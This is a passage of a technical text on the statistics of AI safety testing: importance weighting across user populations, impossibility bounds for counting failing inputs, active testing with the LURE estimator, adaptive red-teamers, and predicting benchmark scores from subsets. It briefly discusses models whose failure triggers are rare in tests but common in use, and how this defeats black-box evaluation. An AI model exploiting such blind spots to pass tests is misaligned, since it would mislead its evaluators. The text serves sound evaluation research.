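The estimator uses a median because of the union bound, which replaces δ with δ/K. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, explain that if only the variance is known to be finite, Chebyshev's inequality is essentially the best guarantee for a plain average. It requires a number of items proportional to 1/δ, so with δ/K that number would again be proportional to K, and sharing the sample would gain little. The median reduces 1/δ to ln(1/δ), and Lugosi and Mendelson show that no other estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor for every distribution with the same variance. One drawback is that B depends on δ, so changing the confidence level also changes the estimate.

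The constants matter in practice. The next table gives the approximate number of items needed for a margin of ±5 percentage points, at 95% confidence for all populations simultaneously, when the populations share 90% of their traffic.

| Method | 3 populations | 100 populations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples, Hoeffding | 2,900 | 166,000 |
| Shared sample, plain average, Chebyshev | 28,000 | 2.9 million |
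| Shared sample, median of block averages | 18,000 | 150,000 |
| Shared sample, plain average, Bernstein | 4,500 | 26,000 |
| Shared sample, rejection sampling, Hoeffding | 1,150 | 18,000 |

For three populations, the median protocol needs six times as many items as drawing a separate sample from each population. The protocol is meant for weights that have no useful maximum. The weights here are bounded, so rejection sampling does far better.

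Rejection sampling works best with a different Q, the one that minimizes the largest weight. If no weight exceeds C, then Q(x) is at least P_k(x)/C for every population k and situation x. Summing over all situations shows that C is at least the sum of each situation's largest P_k(x). A Q proportional to those largest values reaches this minimum. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) proves that the minimum lies between 1 and K. For two populations, it equals 1 plus their *total-variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event.

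For schools, hospitals and law firms, the minimum is 1.2. The evaluators draw 1,200 items, about 900 from the common traffic and 100 from the part specific to each population. To test the schools, they discard the hospital and law-firm items, and the remaining 1,000 or so are a random sample of school traffic. If the model has no failures, the exact binomial limit with δ/3 is 0.41% for each population. Three separate samples of 400 items would give a limit of 1.0% for each.

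When failures are rare, C is a better guide than V to how much larger the test must be, because the upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures grows with the largest weight. For 100 populations with 90% in common, 1 + V is only 3.6 but C is 10.9.

### How much a better protocol could save

If the populations don't overlap, no method improves on separate samples by more than a constant or logarithmic factor. Wu and colleagues prove this with K populations of one item each. The model fails on each item with probability ½ + 2ε or ½ − 2ε, chosen by a coin toss. To estimate a risk to within ε, the evaluators have to tell the two cases apart, which takes on the order of 1/ε² replies. If they collect n replies in total, some item gets n/K or fewer on average, so n must be at least of order K/ε². This bound holds even if they choose each item based on earlier replies. Estimating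 only the highest of the K risks doesn't help either, because any item could have the highest risk.

With overlap, the lower bound is of order V/ε², which matches the protocol apart from the logarithm, but it comes with a condition. The proof fixes any Q, takes the population with the largest d2, and writes S for that value and w for the population's weights. It compares two models that fail on item x with probabilities

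½ + ε·w(x)/S and ½ − ε·w(x)/S

Since the average of w² under Q is S, the two risks differ by 2ε. Each reply to an item from Q carries, on average, information on the order of only ε²/S about which model is being tested, so telling the models apart takes on the order of S/ε² replies. S is at least 1 + V whichever Q the evaluators use. The constant in the bound is small, so for three populations and a margin of 5 points, the theorem rules out only a test of a single item. The theorem describes how the number of replies needed grows, but it is of little use for setting the size of a particular test.

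The condition is that no weight exceeds a small constant, at most one eighth, times S/ε. Otherwise the failure probabilities in the construction could fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Without this *likelihood-ratio condition*, a bound based on d2 alone can require far more items than evaluators need. Suppose P matches Q except in a region that makes up 0.1% of P and one billionth of Q. The weights there are a million, and d2 is about 1,001, so the bound would require about a thousand times as many items as a direct sample from P. But the region can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk, so evaluators who want a margin of 1 point can ignore it.

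Evaluators could also choose a better Q for one population, but they may not be able to for very many. If a million customers have 99% of their traffic in common and the last 1% is specific to each, 1 + V is about 121 even under the best Q. The evaluators can instead test only the common traffic and assume that half of each customer's specific traffic fails, which adds an error of at most half a percentage point. The number of test items this needs doesn't depend on the number of customers. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the largest weight under the best Q is about 11,000, so the bound's condition holds only for margins below about 0.14 percentage points.

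Markov's inequality explains why the two limits fit together. The share of a population with weights above t is at most d2/t, so situations with weights above S/(8ε) make up at most 8ε of the population. The situations that violate the condition therefore add an amount of risk of the same order as the margin. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, prove similar inequalities for many other measures of mismatch and use them to discard situations with very large weights.

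Wu and colleagues do not settle whether the condition can be removed, or whether a "truncated" radius that ignores extreme weights would give matching upper and lower bounds. They expect answering the first question to require new techniques. They have extended the lower bound to evaluators who choose items adaptively, but that result needs a similar condition.

Results for a single population suggest that a truncated radius is a reasonable goal. In *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2021) use weighted losses for most types of situation, but the average observed loss for each type with the largest weights. With the right cut-off, the error is within a constant factor of the best possible at every sample size. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show that the variance often greatly overstates the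 number of items a weighted average needs. When the logarithms of the weights vary little under P, the number needed is on the order of the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the example with the billionth-part region, this exponential is 1.01, while d2 is 1,001. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the gap between the two measures has no upper limit.

### Long lists of populations

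The union bound adds a factor of ln K to the number of replies the protocol needs, and Wu and colleagues prove that this factor is unavoidable even when V is at most 1. They take a set of items whose size is proportional to ln K and let each population be uniform on a different half of it. With Q uniform on the whole set, every weight is 0 or 2. The model fails slightly more often on one of the K halves, and an accurate risk profile would reveal which one. Identifying one of K possibilities takes ln K units of information, but each reply supplies at most 4ε²/3 units, so the test needs on the order of ln(K)/ε² replies.

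This factor has no meaning for an infinite family of populations, so the evaluators need a finite list that approximates the family. If two populations are within ε/2 of each other in total-variation distance, any model's risks under them differ by at most ε/2. The evaluators can therefore estimate the risk for each population on the list and use the estimate from the nearest listed population for every other member of the family.

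For example, suppose each of a conversation's 20 turns is a risky request with probability θ, independently of the others, and customers differ only in θ. One Q can cover every θ with no weight above 6.3, so V is at most 5.3, even though θ can take infinitely many values and there are about a million patterns of risky and ordinary turns. For k turns, the limit on the weights grows roughly with √k, however the model's failures depend on the pattern.

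### Counting the inputs that fail

Some safety claims are about every input rather than an average, such as "the assistant never reveals the key" or "at most 500 account numbers cause an error". A claim that no input fails is a claim about many populations, each containing a single input. These populations do not overlap, and there may be billions of them.

Wu and colleagues show how little a test can establish here. They consider models that take an input of b bits and either pass or fail, and ask for the number of failing inputs to within M. If the number of queries n satisfies

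n · (2M + 1) ≤ 2^b / 4

then no evaluator can do this with probability at least 2/3 for every model in the class, even by choosing queries adaptively. The proof needs only two kinds of model. One never fails. The other fails on 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, starting at a random place.

Until it sees a failure, an adaptive evaluator makes the same queries as it would for the model that never fails. These queries hit the failing interval with probability at most 1/4. Otherwise the evaluator sees only passes and has to give the same answer for both models. One model has no failing inputs and the other has 2M + 1, so any answer is off by more than M for at least one of them. If a coin toss decides which model the evaluator faces, the answer is wrong with probability at least ¾ · ½ = 3/8, which is more than the permitted 1/3.

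For a concrete case, let the input be a 30-bit account number, so that there are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible inputs. A payment agent mishandles 1,001 consecutive numbers, and the evaluators test 100,000 numbers fixed in advance. Each tested number lies in at most 1,001 of the possible intervals, so the probability of a hit is at most

100,000 · 1,001 / (2³⁰ − 1,000) = 9.3%

The test misses the whole interval at least 90.7% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding a failure, evaluators who sample account numbers at random need about 3.2 million. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the general formula for this sample size as ln(1/η) divided by the failing share, where η is the allowed probability of a miss.

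The faulty agent is also very simple. It needs only two comparisons to check whether a number lies in the interval, and the interval's two endpoints take only 60 bits to store. The impossibility result therefore holds even for small circuits, and even when the number of queries is much larger than the number of bits needed to describe the model. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks and transformers but don't prove them.

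### Why bounds on average risk survive

This is consistent with the exact binomial bound. If the evaluators draw the 100,000 account numbers at random and find no failures, the limit on the risk is 0.0030% at 95% confidence. The faulty agent's risk under a uniform distribution is 0.000093%, well below that limit. The limit allows about 32,000 failing numbers, so the test can rule out a hundred thousand failing numbers but can't distinguish 1,001 from none. An error of 500 in the count is an error of less than one in two million in the risk, and the number of test items needed for that precision grows with the number of possible inputs.

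The limit covers only the distribution that the evaluators sampled, so it doesn't protect a bank that holds all 1,001 numbers. Srivastava proves that when a model's triggers are rare in tests but common in use, evaluators who see only its replies cannot reliably estimate its deployment risk as long as the expected number of triggering test items is small.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, restate claims of absence so that a test can support them. Evaluators set a threshold rate in advance and test whether the model's true rate of the dangerous behavior is below it. This works for harms that matter in proportion to their frequency, but it's less useful when a single failure would be a disaster or when an attacker can search for an input that causes failure.

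### What structure can restore

A finite test can support a claim about every input if we know that failures, when there are any, can't be limited to a small share of inputs. Wu and colleagues use *parity functions* as an example. A parity function selects some of the input bits and returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Suppose the evaluators know that the model fails exactly where some unknown parity function returns 1. If the function selects no bits, the model never fails. Otherwise, flipping any selected bit turns a failure into a pass and vice versa, so exactly half of all inputs fail.

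Each random query then has an even chance of exposing a faulty model. Five queries without a failure are enough for 95% confidence that no input fails, and after 20 the chance of missing a fault is below one in a million. With 30-bit inputs, evaluators can reach certainty with 30 chosen queries, with a different single bit switched on in each, because the model fails on such an input exactly when the function selects that bit.

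The parity class contains 2³⁰ functions, about as many as there are intervals of 1,001 account numbers, so the size of the class doesn't explain why one is easy to test and the other is hard. The difficulty depends on the smallest number of inputs on which a faulty model can fail. If that number is at least a share p of all inputs, about ln(1/δ)/p random queries without a failure rule out every faulty model at confidence 1 − δ. Evaluators who know only that the failures form one block of at least 1,001 account numbers can be certain of finding it by testing every 1,001st number, which takes about 1.07 million queries. They need to learn this from something other than the test results, such as the agent's design or an inspection of its code, because the passes are equally consistent with a shorter block between two tested numbers.

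## Items chosen one after another with known probabilities

Judging the replies in a safety test often takes longer than producing them. A model can answer 10,000 prompts overnight, but an expert may need half an hour to decide whether one reply would help someone build a weapon. Evaluators who can have only 1,000 replies judged would like to choose the ones that look most suspicious and to revise their suspicions as results come in.

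*Active testing* chooses items one after another from a fixed *pool* of N items. The evaluators give each item in the pool a probability of being drawn next, draw one, get its label (the judge's verdict) and update the probabilities for the rest. Because they set the probabilities, they can record them and correct for them when estimating the *pool risk*, R_pool, which is the average loss over the N items. The pool risk differs from the risk R under P unless the pool is very large and itself a random sample from P.

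### A pool of four items

Suppose the pool consists of items A, B, C and D, and the model fails only on A, so the pool risk is 25%. The evaluators suspect A and can label only two items. As long as A is in the pool, they draw it with probability 1/2 and split the other 1/2 equally among the other remaining items.

| Draws | Probability | Plain average | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
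| A second | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| A not drawn | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all draws | | 37.5% | 25% |

The plain average is too high because the evaluators gave the failing item a higher chance of being drawn. Ordinary importance weights multiply each loss by 1/(Nq), where q is the probability of drawing that item. The resulting estimate is too low, averaging 18.75%, because the weights do not account for the fact that the second draw cannot return the item already labelled.

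The corrected estimate comes from Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*. Suppose the evaluators have labelled m − 1 items, whose losses add up to S, and draw the next one with probability q_m. Its loss is ℓ_m. Averaged over the draw, ℓ_m/q_m equals the total loss of all the items still in the pool, because each of them contributes its probability times its loss divided by that probability. The quantity

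a_m = ( S + ℓ_m/q_m ) / N

therefore has mean R_pool, whatever happened in the earlier draws.

The average of a₁ to aₙ is already an unbiased estimate, but it counts early items too heavily, since their losses appear again in every later S. Even with uniform draws, it gives the first item more weight than the last. Farquhar and colleagues remove this imbalance by multiplying each a_m by a constant

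c_m = N(N − n) / ( (N − m)(N − m + 1) )

These constants average 1 and don't depend on the results, so the estimate stays unbiased. Collecting the terms that belong to each item gives the *levelled unbiased risk estimator*, or LURE:

R̂_LURE = ( v₁ℓ₁ + v₂ℓ₂ + … + vₙℓₙ ) / n

v_m = 1 + (N − n)/(N − m) · ( 1/((N − m + 1)·q_m) − 1 )

The product (N − m + 1)·q_m is the ratio of the item's selection probability to its probability under a uniform draw from the items still in the pool. For A on the first draw it is 4 · ½ = 2, so the weight is 1 + ⅔ · (½ − 1) = ⅔, and the estimate is half of that, 1/3. Every weight is 1 if the draws are uniform or if the evaluators label the whole pool. In the second case, the estimate equals the pool risk.

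In this example, LURE has a third of the variance of a plain average over two items drawn uniformly. But if the failing item is D instead of A, the same selection rule gives a variance 44% higher than uniform draws. The estimate is unbiased in both cases, so a poor guess about where the failures are only reduces its precision.

The selection rule can depend on every earlier label, but it must give each remaining item a positive probability. If it never selects certain items, LURE underestimates the pool risk, on average, by the total loss on those items divided by N. To fix a rule that always picks the top-ranked item, Farquhar and colleagues suggest drawing uniformly with some probability and following the rule otherwise. LURE also assumes that nobody has adjusted the model in response to the labels.

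### Errors without independence

The terms a₁ to aₙ depend on one another, because the result on one item changes the probabilities for the next. Hoeffding's proof used independence to split an expected value into a product of n factors. Without independence, the expected value can still be bounded by a product of n factors, working back from the last draw. Given the first n − 1 draws, the last error, R_pool − aₙ, has mean zero, so the expected value of its exponential factor is at most the usual bound. That bound is the same whatever the earlier draws were, so it can be taken outside the expected value. The same step then applies to draw n − 1, and so on back to the first. The running totals of these errors form a *martingale*, a sequence whose expected next change is always zero, given the past.

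The margin depends on the smallest selection probability. Suppose each remaining item has a probability of at least β/N of being chosen at every draw. For uniform draws, β is 1. If the evaluators draw uniformly half the time and choose items they suspect the rest of the time, β is at least 0.5. Given the past, a_m lies in an interval of width at most 1/β, so the martingale version of Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin 1/β times as wide as for independent items. With 1,000 labels and β = 0.1, the margin is 39 percentage points.

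Freedman's inequality, from 1975, makes use of the variance. If no error exceeds b and the variances of the errors, each given the past, average at most v, then

Pr(average error ≥ ε) ≤ exp( −nε² / (2v + 2bε/3) )

For an upper limit on the risk, the error that matters is R_pool − a_m. It never exceeds 1, since a_m cannot be negative. Its variance is at most the sum of ℓ²/(N²q) over the remaining items, and because ℓ² is at most ℓ and 1/q at most N/β, this is at most R_pool/β. With R̂ for the average of the a_m, the result is

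R_pool ≤ R̂ + √( 2·R_pool·ln(1/δ) / (nβ) ) + 2 ln(1/δ) / (3n)

which is a quadratic inequality in √R_pool. For 1,000 labels from a pool of 10,000, the constants c_m lie between 0.90 and 1.11, and using LURE instead changes the limits below by less than 0.3 percentage points.

If the test finds no failures, a direct argument does better. Until the evaluators draw a failing item, all the failing items are still in the pool, so each draw finds one with probability at least β·R_pool. The probability of n draws without a failure is then at most (1 − β·R_pool)ⁿ, and

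R_pool ≤ ( 1 − δ^(1/n) ) / β

This is the exact binomial limit divided by β. The table shows upper limits on the pool risk at 95% confidence for 1,000 labels.

| Floor β | No failures | Estimate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform draws) | 0.30% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.60% | 3.1% |
| 0.1 | 3.0% | 8.2% |
| 0.01 | 30% | 62% |

When a test finds no failures, uniform draws give the best guarantee, because the limits must hold even if the evaluators' suspicions were worthless and all the failures are among the items they were least likely to draw. Active testing is more useful when there are failures to find and the evaluators have a good idea where they are.

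### From the pool to the population

A guarantee for the pool does not extend to P if experts wrote the pool by hand. If the pool is an independent random sample from P, the variance of LURE has two parts. The first is the variance of the loss divided by N, which would remain even if the evaluators labelled all N items. The second comes from labelling only n of them, and it tends to be the larger part because n is usually much smaller than N.

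A limit for the population has to allow for both. Suppose a pool of 10,000 prompts comes from P, the floor is 0.5, and none of the 1,000 labels is a failure. The evaluators can split the 5% error probability equally between the two limits. At 97.5% confidence, the pool risk is at most 0.74%, so at most 73 of the prompts fail. The exact binomial limit for 73 failures in 10,000, again at 97.5% confidence, is 0.92%, which is the limit on R at 95% confidence.

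Evaluators can also work without a fixed pool. In *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010) studied a stream of items drawn independently from P. The evaluator looks at each item, chooses a probability P_i based on everything seen so far, and gets the label with that probability. To estimate R, the evaluator divides the loss on each labelled item by its P_i, adds up the results, and divides the total by n, the number of items in the stream, including unlabelled ones. The expected value of this estimate is R.

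For losses between 0 and 1, their theorem bounds the error of this estimate by

√( 2rt/n ) + √( 2t/n ) + rt/(3n)

with probability at least 1 − 2(3 + log₂ r_max)·e^(−t/2). Here r is 1 divided by the smallest P_i among the items on which the model fails, and r_max is an upper limit on 1/P_i that the evaluators know in advance. A very cautious r_max costs little, because it appears only inside a logarithm. The actual smallest probability r matters much more, although the evaluators don't know the losses on the items they skipped and must usually take the minimum over all items.

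For 10,000 items at 95% confidence, the margin is 8.8 percentage points if the evaluators label every item, 20 points if the smallest labelling probability is 0.1, and 58 points if it is 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality gives 1.4 points when every item is labelled, so much of the margin comes from the constants in the bound used here. If no labelled item fails, the direct argument again gives a much tighter bound. Each item in the stream produces a labelled failure with probability at least βR, where β is now the smallest allowed P_i. With 10,000 items, β = 0.1 and no labelled failures, the upper limit on R is 0.30%, the same as for 1,000 labelled items drawn at random.

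### Many models on one pool

Suppose the evaluators test several versions of a model on the same draws and choose a version after seeing the results. The uniform bound is simpler for a fixed pool than for independent items. Each version has a fixed pattern of passes and failures on the N items in the pool, and two versions with the same pattern have the same pool risk and the same estimate in every possible run of the test. The class produces at most G(N) patterns, where G is the growth function, so the union bound replaces δ with δ/G(N) in the limits above. The proof needs no second sample because the pool risk depends only on these N items. The rule for selecting items may use the labels of all versions at once, provided that the recorded probabilities take this into account.

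The harm-score filter with an adjustable threshold can produce at most 10,001 patterns on a pool of 10,000 harmful prompts. If the chosen filter missed none of 1,000 labelled prompts, the limit on the share of the pool it misses is 1.2% with uniform draws and 2.4% with a floor of 0.5. For a class that can produce all 2^10,000 patterns, the limit is above 99% even with uniform draws.

Beygelzimer and colleagues prove a related bound on the difference between the error rate of each classifier in a finite list and that of the best one. It depends on the smallest selection probability only among items on which the two classifiers disagree, so evaluators choosing between two filters can skip most of the prompts on which both agree without widening the margin. The bound also holds for all sample sizes simultaneously, so they can stop at any time. But with 50 classifiers and 10,000 items, the margin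 is 31 points even if they label every item.

### An attacker who writes new items

The martingale argument also covers a red-teamer who writes each new prompt after seeing the last reply, as long as a single model is fixed in advance. In each round, the red-teamer's next prompt has some distribution given the past, and the model has an expected loss under that distribution. The average observed loss is close to the average of these expected losses, with the same margin as in Hoeffding's inequality. This guarantee can fail when the model is chosen from many, even for thresholds, which are easy to handle when items are independent.

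The harm-score filter from before can have any threshold between 0 and 1. The attacker starts with this whole interval and tosses a coin in each round. On heads, he sends a harmful prompt whose score is the midpoint of the current interval, then keeps the lower half, where every threshold blocks that prompt. On tails, he sends a harmful prompt that every threshold blocks, then keeps the upper half, where every threshold would have missed the midpoint prompt.

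After any number of rounds, the thresholds still in the interval have blocked everything the attacker sent, so their empirical risk is zero. But in about half the rounds, they would have missed the prompt if the coin had shown heads. Their expected loss was 50% in those rounds and averages about 25% over all rounds. More rounds don't shrink this gap, even though the class has VC dimension 1.

Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2013), in *Sequential Complexities and Uniform Martingale Laws of Large Numbers*, worked out which classes avoid this problem. They replace the list of n items in the definition of VC dimension with a binary tree. Each node holds an item, and the result on that item determines which branch leads to the next one. The *Littlestone dimension* is the greatest depth of a tree in which every path from top to bottom matches the results of some model in the class. If all nodes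 at the same depth hold the same item, this reduces to the VC dimension. Thresholds on the real line have infinite Littlestone dimension because a binary search can continue forever.

For pass/fail losses, a uniform guarantee against every attacker exists exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. For graded losses, a version of this dimension that requires a minimum gap between scores and thresholds must be finite for every gap size. The proof adapts symmetrisation by drawing each imaginary item from the same distribution as the real one, given the same past. It then counts patterns along each path of the tree instead of over the whole tree. *A Gapped Scale-Sensitive Dimension and Lower Bounds for Offset Rademacher Complexity* (2025) modifies the dimension for graded losses so that it is never larger than the original and still controls these counts.

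The known constants are large. For a class with Littlestone dimension 1, the bound of Rakhlin and colleagues requires about 304,000 items for a margin of 10 points at 95% confidence, compared with 184 for a single model. If the threshold is stored as a 32-bit number, the attacker's search ends after 32 rounds, and a union bound over all 2³² thresholds gives a margin of 11 points with 1,000 items.

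All these margins apply to the average loss on the prompts this attacker was likely to send, given how the test went. Evaluators cannot reweight the result to P if they don't know the attacker's probabilities.

### Active testing of language models

To reduce labelling, the ideal rule in active testing draws each item with a probability proportional to its expected loss. Evaluators don't know the expected loss, so they estimate it with a *surrogate*, usually a second model that predicts the correct label. The ideal rule conflicts with a high minimum selection probability, because an item that the surrogate predicts to be safe gets almost no chance of selection.

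Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, tested Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion weights and Gemma 3 with 4 billion. The tasks included judging the sentiment of film reviews and detecting hate speech. They gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and then left it unchanged, whereas earlier methods retrained it after every label. They drew up to 400 items from pools of 2,200 to 10,000 and used LURE. In their main comparison, the squared error was 32% lower than with random sampling (the median over tasks, models and budgets). Under random sampling, squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a random sample would need about 1.5 times as many labels to do as well. The 7-billion-weight surrogate was good enough to guide tests of the 70-billion-weight model.

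Their stated target is the population risk, and they checked the estimates against a separate test set on every task but one. For that task, a collection of financial news, they had so little data that they used the pool itself.

Active testing did poorly in one combination, the film reviews with the 70-billion-weight model as both surrogate and target. Berrada and colleagues traced this to wrong labels. Of the 45 reviews on which the target's loss was highest, 75% had the wrong label, and the problem disappeared when they removed the 136 reviews with the highest losses. A rule that selects items for disagreement with a good surrogate will pick out the judge's mistakes as readily as the model's. This problem could be larger in a safety test, where real failures may be rarer than the judge's errors.

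Since evaluators normally run such a test only once, Berrada and colleagues also estimate the squared error of the risk estimate by resampling the weighted losses from that run. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true squared error 88% of the time overall and about 94% of the time in most runs with at least 100 labels. These intervals have no theoretical guarantee because resampling ignores how the draws depend on one another. They also show how far off the estimate tends to be, but don't put an upper limit on the risk. The bounds above don't provide a limit either, because the loss in these experiments is logarithmic and has no maximum.

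In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted LURE in two ways for models that write out full answers. Neither version beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to surrogates often being confident about items on which the target fails. The sampler rarely picks such items, and when it does pick one, that item's huge weight dominates the estimate.

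Their own method divides the pool into five groups according to how much the surrogate's ten answers to a question differ in meaning. It assigns more labels to groups where the answers vary more, then draws items uniformly within each group. The method is named after Jerzy Neyman's rule for surveys, which allocates interviews in proportion to a group's size times its standard deviation. The allocation does not depend on the labels themselves, so the selection probabilities are known before the test begins.

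The stated target is the pool risk, for pools of 198 to 12,032 items. With 70 labels, the squared error was up to 28% lower than with random sampling.

| Benchmark | Pool | Random labels | Labels for the same error | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 3,000 | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench | 4,329 | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

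A better allocation would reduce the error only slightly. On MMLU-Redux, the method's squared error averaged 83.7% of random sampling's. An allocation based on the target's true variation in each group, which can be known only after labelling every item, reached 82.8%.

The method avoids extreme weights because the allocation rule adds a constant of 0.75 to a measure of variation that is never more than 0.5. Rounding aside, no group is sampled at less than 0.6 times the average rate. Even this mildly uneven sampling raises the upper limit on the pool risk when a test finds no failures. If a model had no failures on 70 items, the limit would be 4.2% with random sampling and 7.0% with this design. A lower squared error on ordinary benchmarks therefore doesn't guarantee a tighter upper limit on a rare failure.

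### Subsets that predict the full score

Some developers test every new model on the same small subset of a benchmark. The items outside the subset have a selection probability of zero, so weighting cannot correct for their absence. In the pool of four, if someone always labels A and B, the draw provides no information about C and D. The estimate for the full benchmark then depends on a predictor that infers the missing results from the observed ones.

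*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) describes the main approaches. Anchor Points groups items on which earlier models had similar results and tests one item from each group. tinyBenchmarks uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each question a difficulty and a measure of how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. tinyBenchmarks estimates these values from the results of 319 models and predicts full scores on benchmarks such as MMLU to within about 2 points on average. metabench uses results from more than 5,000 models to shrink a collection of six benchmarks to less than 3% of its size. All three methods assume that new models will fail in the same patterns as old ones.

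*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tests this assumption with 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, using results from at least 84 models on each. One experiment fits the methods to a random three quarters of the models and predicts the scores of the rest. The other fits them to the weaker half of the models and predicts the scores of the top 30%, which is closer to the position of a developer with a new model. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

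| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Similar models, 100 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Anchor Points, weighted | 4.9 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| tinyBenchmarks (GP-IRT) | 3.3 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 2.1 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Best of 10,000 such regressions | 2.7 | 2.0 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
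| Random sample with corrected predictions (AIPW) | 3.3 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

For similar models, a regression on randomly chosen items did better than most methods that choose items carefully, so the benefit comes mainly from the predictor. For stronger models, the same regression was off by 13.6 points with 50 items and 11.1 with 200, while the error of a plain random sample fell from 4.6 to 2.0. Adding items reduces random error, but it can't correct a predictor trained on the wrong models.

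In Zhang and colleagues' averages for similar models, a random sample of 100 items had an error of 3.3 points, while the best method had an error of 2.7 points with 50 items. These averages don't support their statement, which they also make, that random sampling with twice the data beats every other method even for similar models. The statement is correct for stronger models.

The exception in the last row, *augmented inverse propensity weighting* (AIPW), uses the predictor without relying on it. The evaluators draw n items at random and compute

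(average loss on the sample) + (N − n)/N · (average prediction off the sample − average prediction on it)

If the predictor is too optimistic by the same amount on every item, the error cancels out. If it is useless, the random sample still gives a reasonable estimate. AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks for stronger models, but its average error was only 12.6% lower with 50 items and 2.3% lower with 200. The gain depends on how well the predictions match the target model's results, so it shrinks for models unlike those used to build the predictor. On the image benchmark ImageNet, AIPW with 50 items had a lower average error than a plain sample of 100, but a higher one for the least similar models.

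A bad predictor can increase the number of labels needed. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) develops a closely related correction and applies it to deforestation with a deliberately crude predictor. The corrected method needed 40 labelled points to reach a conclusion that the classical method reached with 35.

Later work has tried to depend less on results from earlier models. In *Scales++*, Bean and colleagues have a language model rate each item for 16 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science. The method then picks a varied subset based on these ratings, without using any results from earlier models. Its predictions of the full score were off by an average of 3.2 points with 0.25% of the Open LLM Leaderboard's items, and by 2.9 points with 2% of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. The method still assumes that a model does about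 equally well on items with similar ratings, but a safety failure set off by an odd phrase or a particular language may not be related to any of the 16 ratings.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's scores on whole benchmarks from its scores on others. It examines why some of its 133 target benchmarks are harder to predict, testing factors such as sparse data and the lack of similar benchmarks. It then combines such signals with the disagreement between several predictors to estimate how reliable each prediction is. These estimates can warn developers about doubtful predictions, but predictors fitted to the same earlier models can agree and still all be wrong about a new one.

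An average error of 3 points is acceptable for ranking models by accuracy, but it is ten times the 0.30% upper limit on the failure rate that 1,000 random items give when the model fails none of them. Evaluators who want both a ranking and a low upper limit can divide their labels. If they label 100 items in a fixed subset and 900 drawn at random from the whole benchmark, and the model fails none, the random sample alone gives an upper limit of 0.33%.

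## Items chosen with unknown probabilities

Active testing can correct for uneven selection because the evaluators set the selection probabilities. Nobody records these probabilities when a red-teamer saves only the best prompts from a session, or when a developer builds a test from conversations that went wrong. The conclusions evaluators can still draw from such a test depend on how its items were chosen.

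If selection depended only on *recorded features* of an item, such as its topic, language or length, importance weights can correct the resulting bias. The evaluators must know each category's share of P and of Q, and the choice within each category must have been as good as random. The second condition often fails. When *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) replaced the prompts of a 2024 safety benchmark with newly generated ones, models did worse on average, and the more compliant models' scores fell most. Scores depend on who or what wrote the prompts, and category weights don't correct for that.

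People may also have kept some prompts because a model failed on them. Prompts on the same topic then had different chances of entering the test depending on the model's result, so weighting by topic can't correct the estimate. To correct it, the evaluators would need to know how much more likely people were to keep a prompt the model failed than one it passed.

Finally, selection may have left part of P *without any items*. Weighting cannot fix this because that part has no items to weight, so the evaluators need either new items from it or an assumption about how often the model fails there. A single test set can have all three problems.

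### Prompts kept because they worked

Suppose red-teamers try 10,000 random prompts from P on a model with a risk of 1%. The model fails on 100 and passes on 9,900. If the red-teamers keep every failing prompt and one in ten of the others, they end up with 100 failures among 1,090 items, or 9.2%. In general, if failing prompts are c times as likely to be kept, the failure rate q in the set satisfies

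q/(1 − q) = c · R/(1 − R)

so selection multiplies the odds of failure by c. To undo it, the evaluators divide the odds by c. For example, 92 failures in a set of 1,000 give an exact upper limit of 10.8% on q at 95% confidence. With c = 10, this becomes a limit of 1.2% on R. That is lower than the 1.7% from 10 failures in 1,000 random items, because the selected set contains more failures to count.

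These results depend on the factor of ten, which evaluators cannot estimate from the test set alone. A failure rate of 9.2% is equally consistent with a risk of 1% and c = 10, a risk of 0.1% and c = 101, or a risk of 9.2% and c = 1. If the evaluators assume a factor of 10 and the true factor is 5, they will report a risk of 1% for a model whose risk is 2%. With a log of the discarded prompts, they could calculate c, but they could also calculate the failure rate among all the prompts tried without using c.

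Setting an upper limit on the risk requires much less knowledge. If failing prompts were at least as likely to be kept as passing ones, R is no higher than q, so 10.8% is a valid upper limit.

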